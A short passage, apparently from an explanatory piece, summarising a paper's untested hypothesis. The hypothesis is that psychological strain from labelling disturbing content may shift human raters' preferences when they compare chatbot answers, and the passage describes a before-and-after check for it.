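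This is a hypothesis, and the paper contains a plan for testing it but no data. Most public evidence of psychological strain comes from people who label disturbing content, not from people who compare chatbot answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that the same workers may move between these jobs, so rotating them to give relief could carry the effects of one job into the other. Developers could check for this by giving raters the same comparisons before and after a period of distressing work. Random changes would suggest tiredness or weak preferences, while a consistent shift towards one kind of answer would support the hypothesis.
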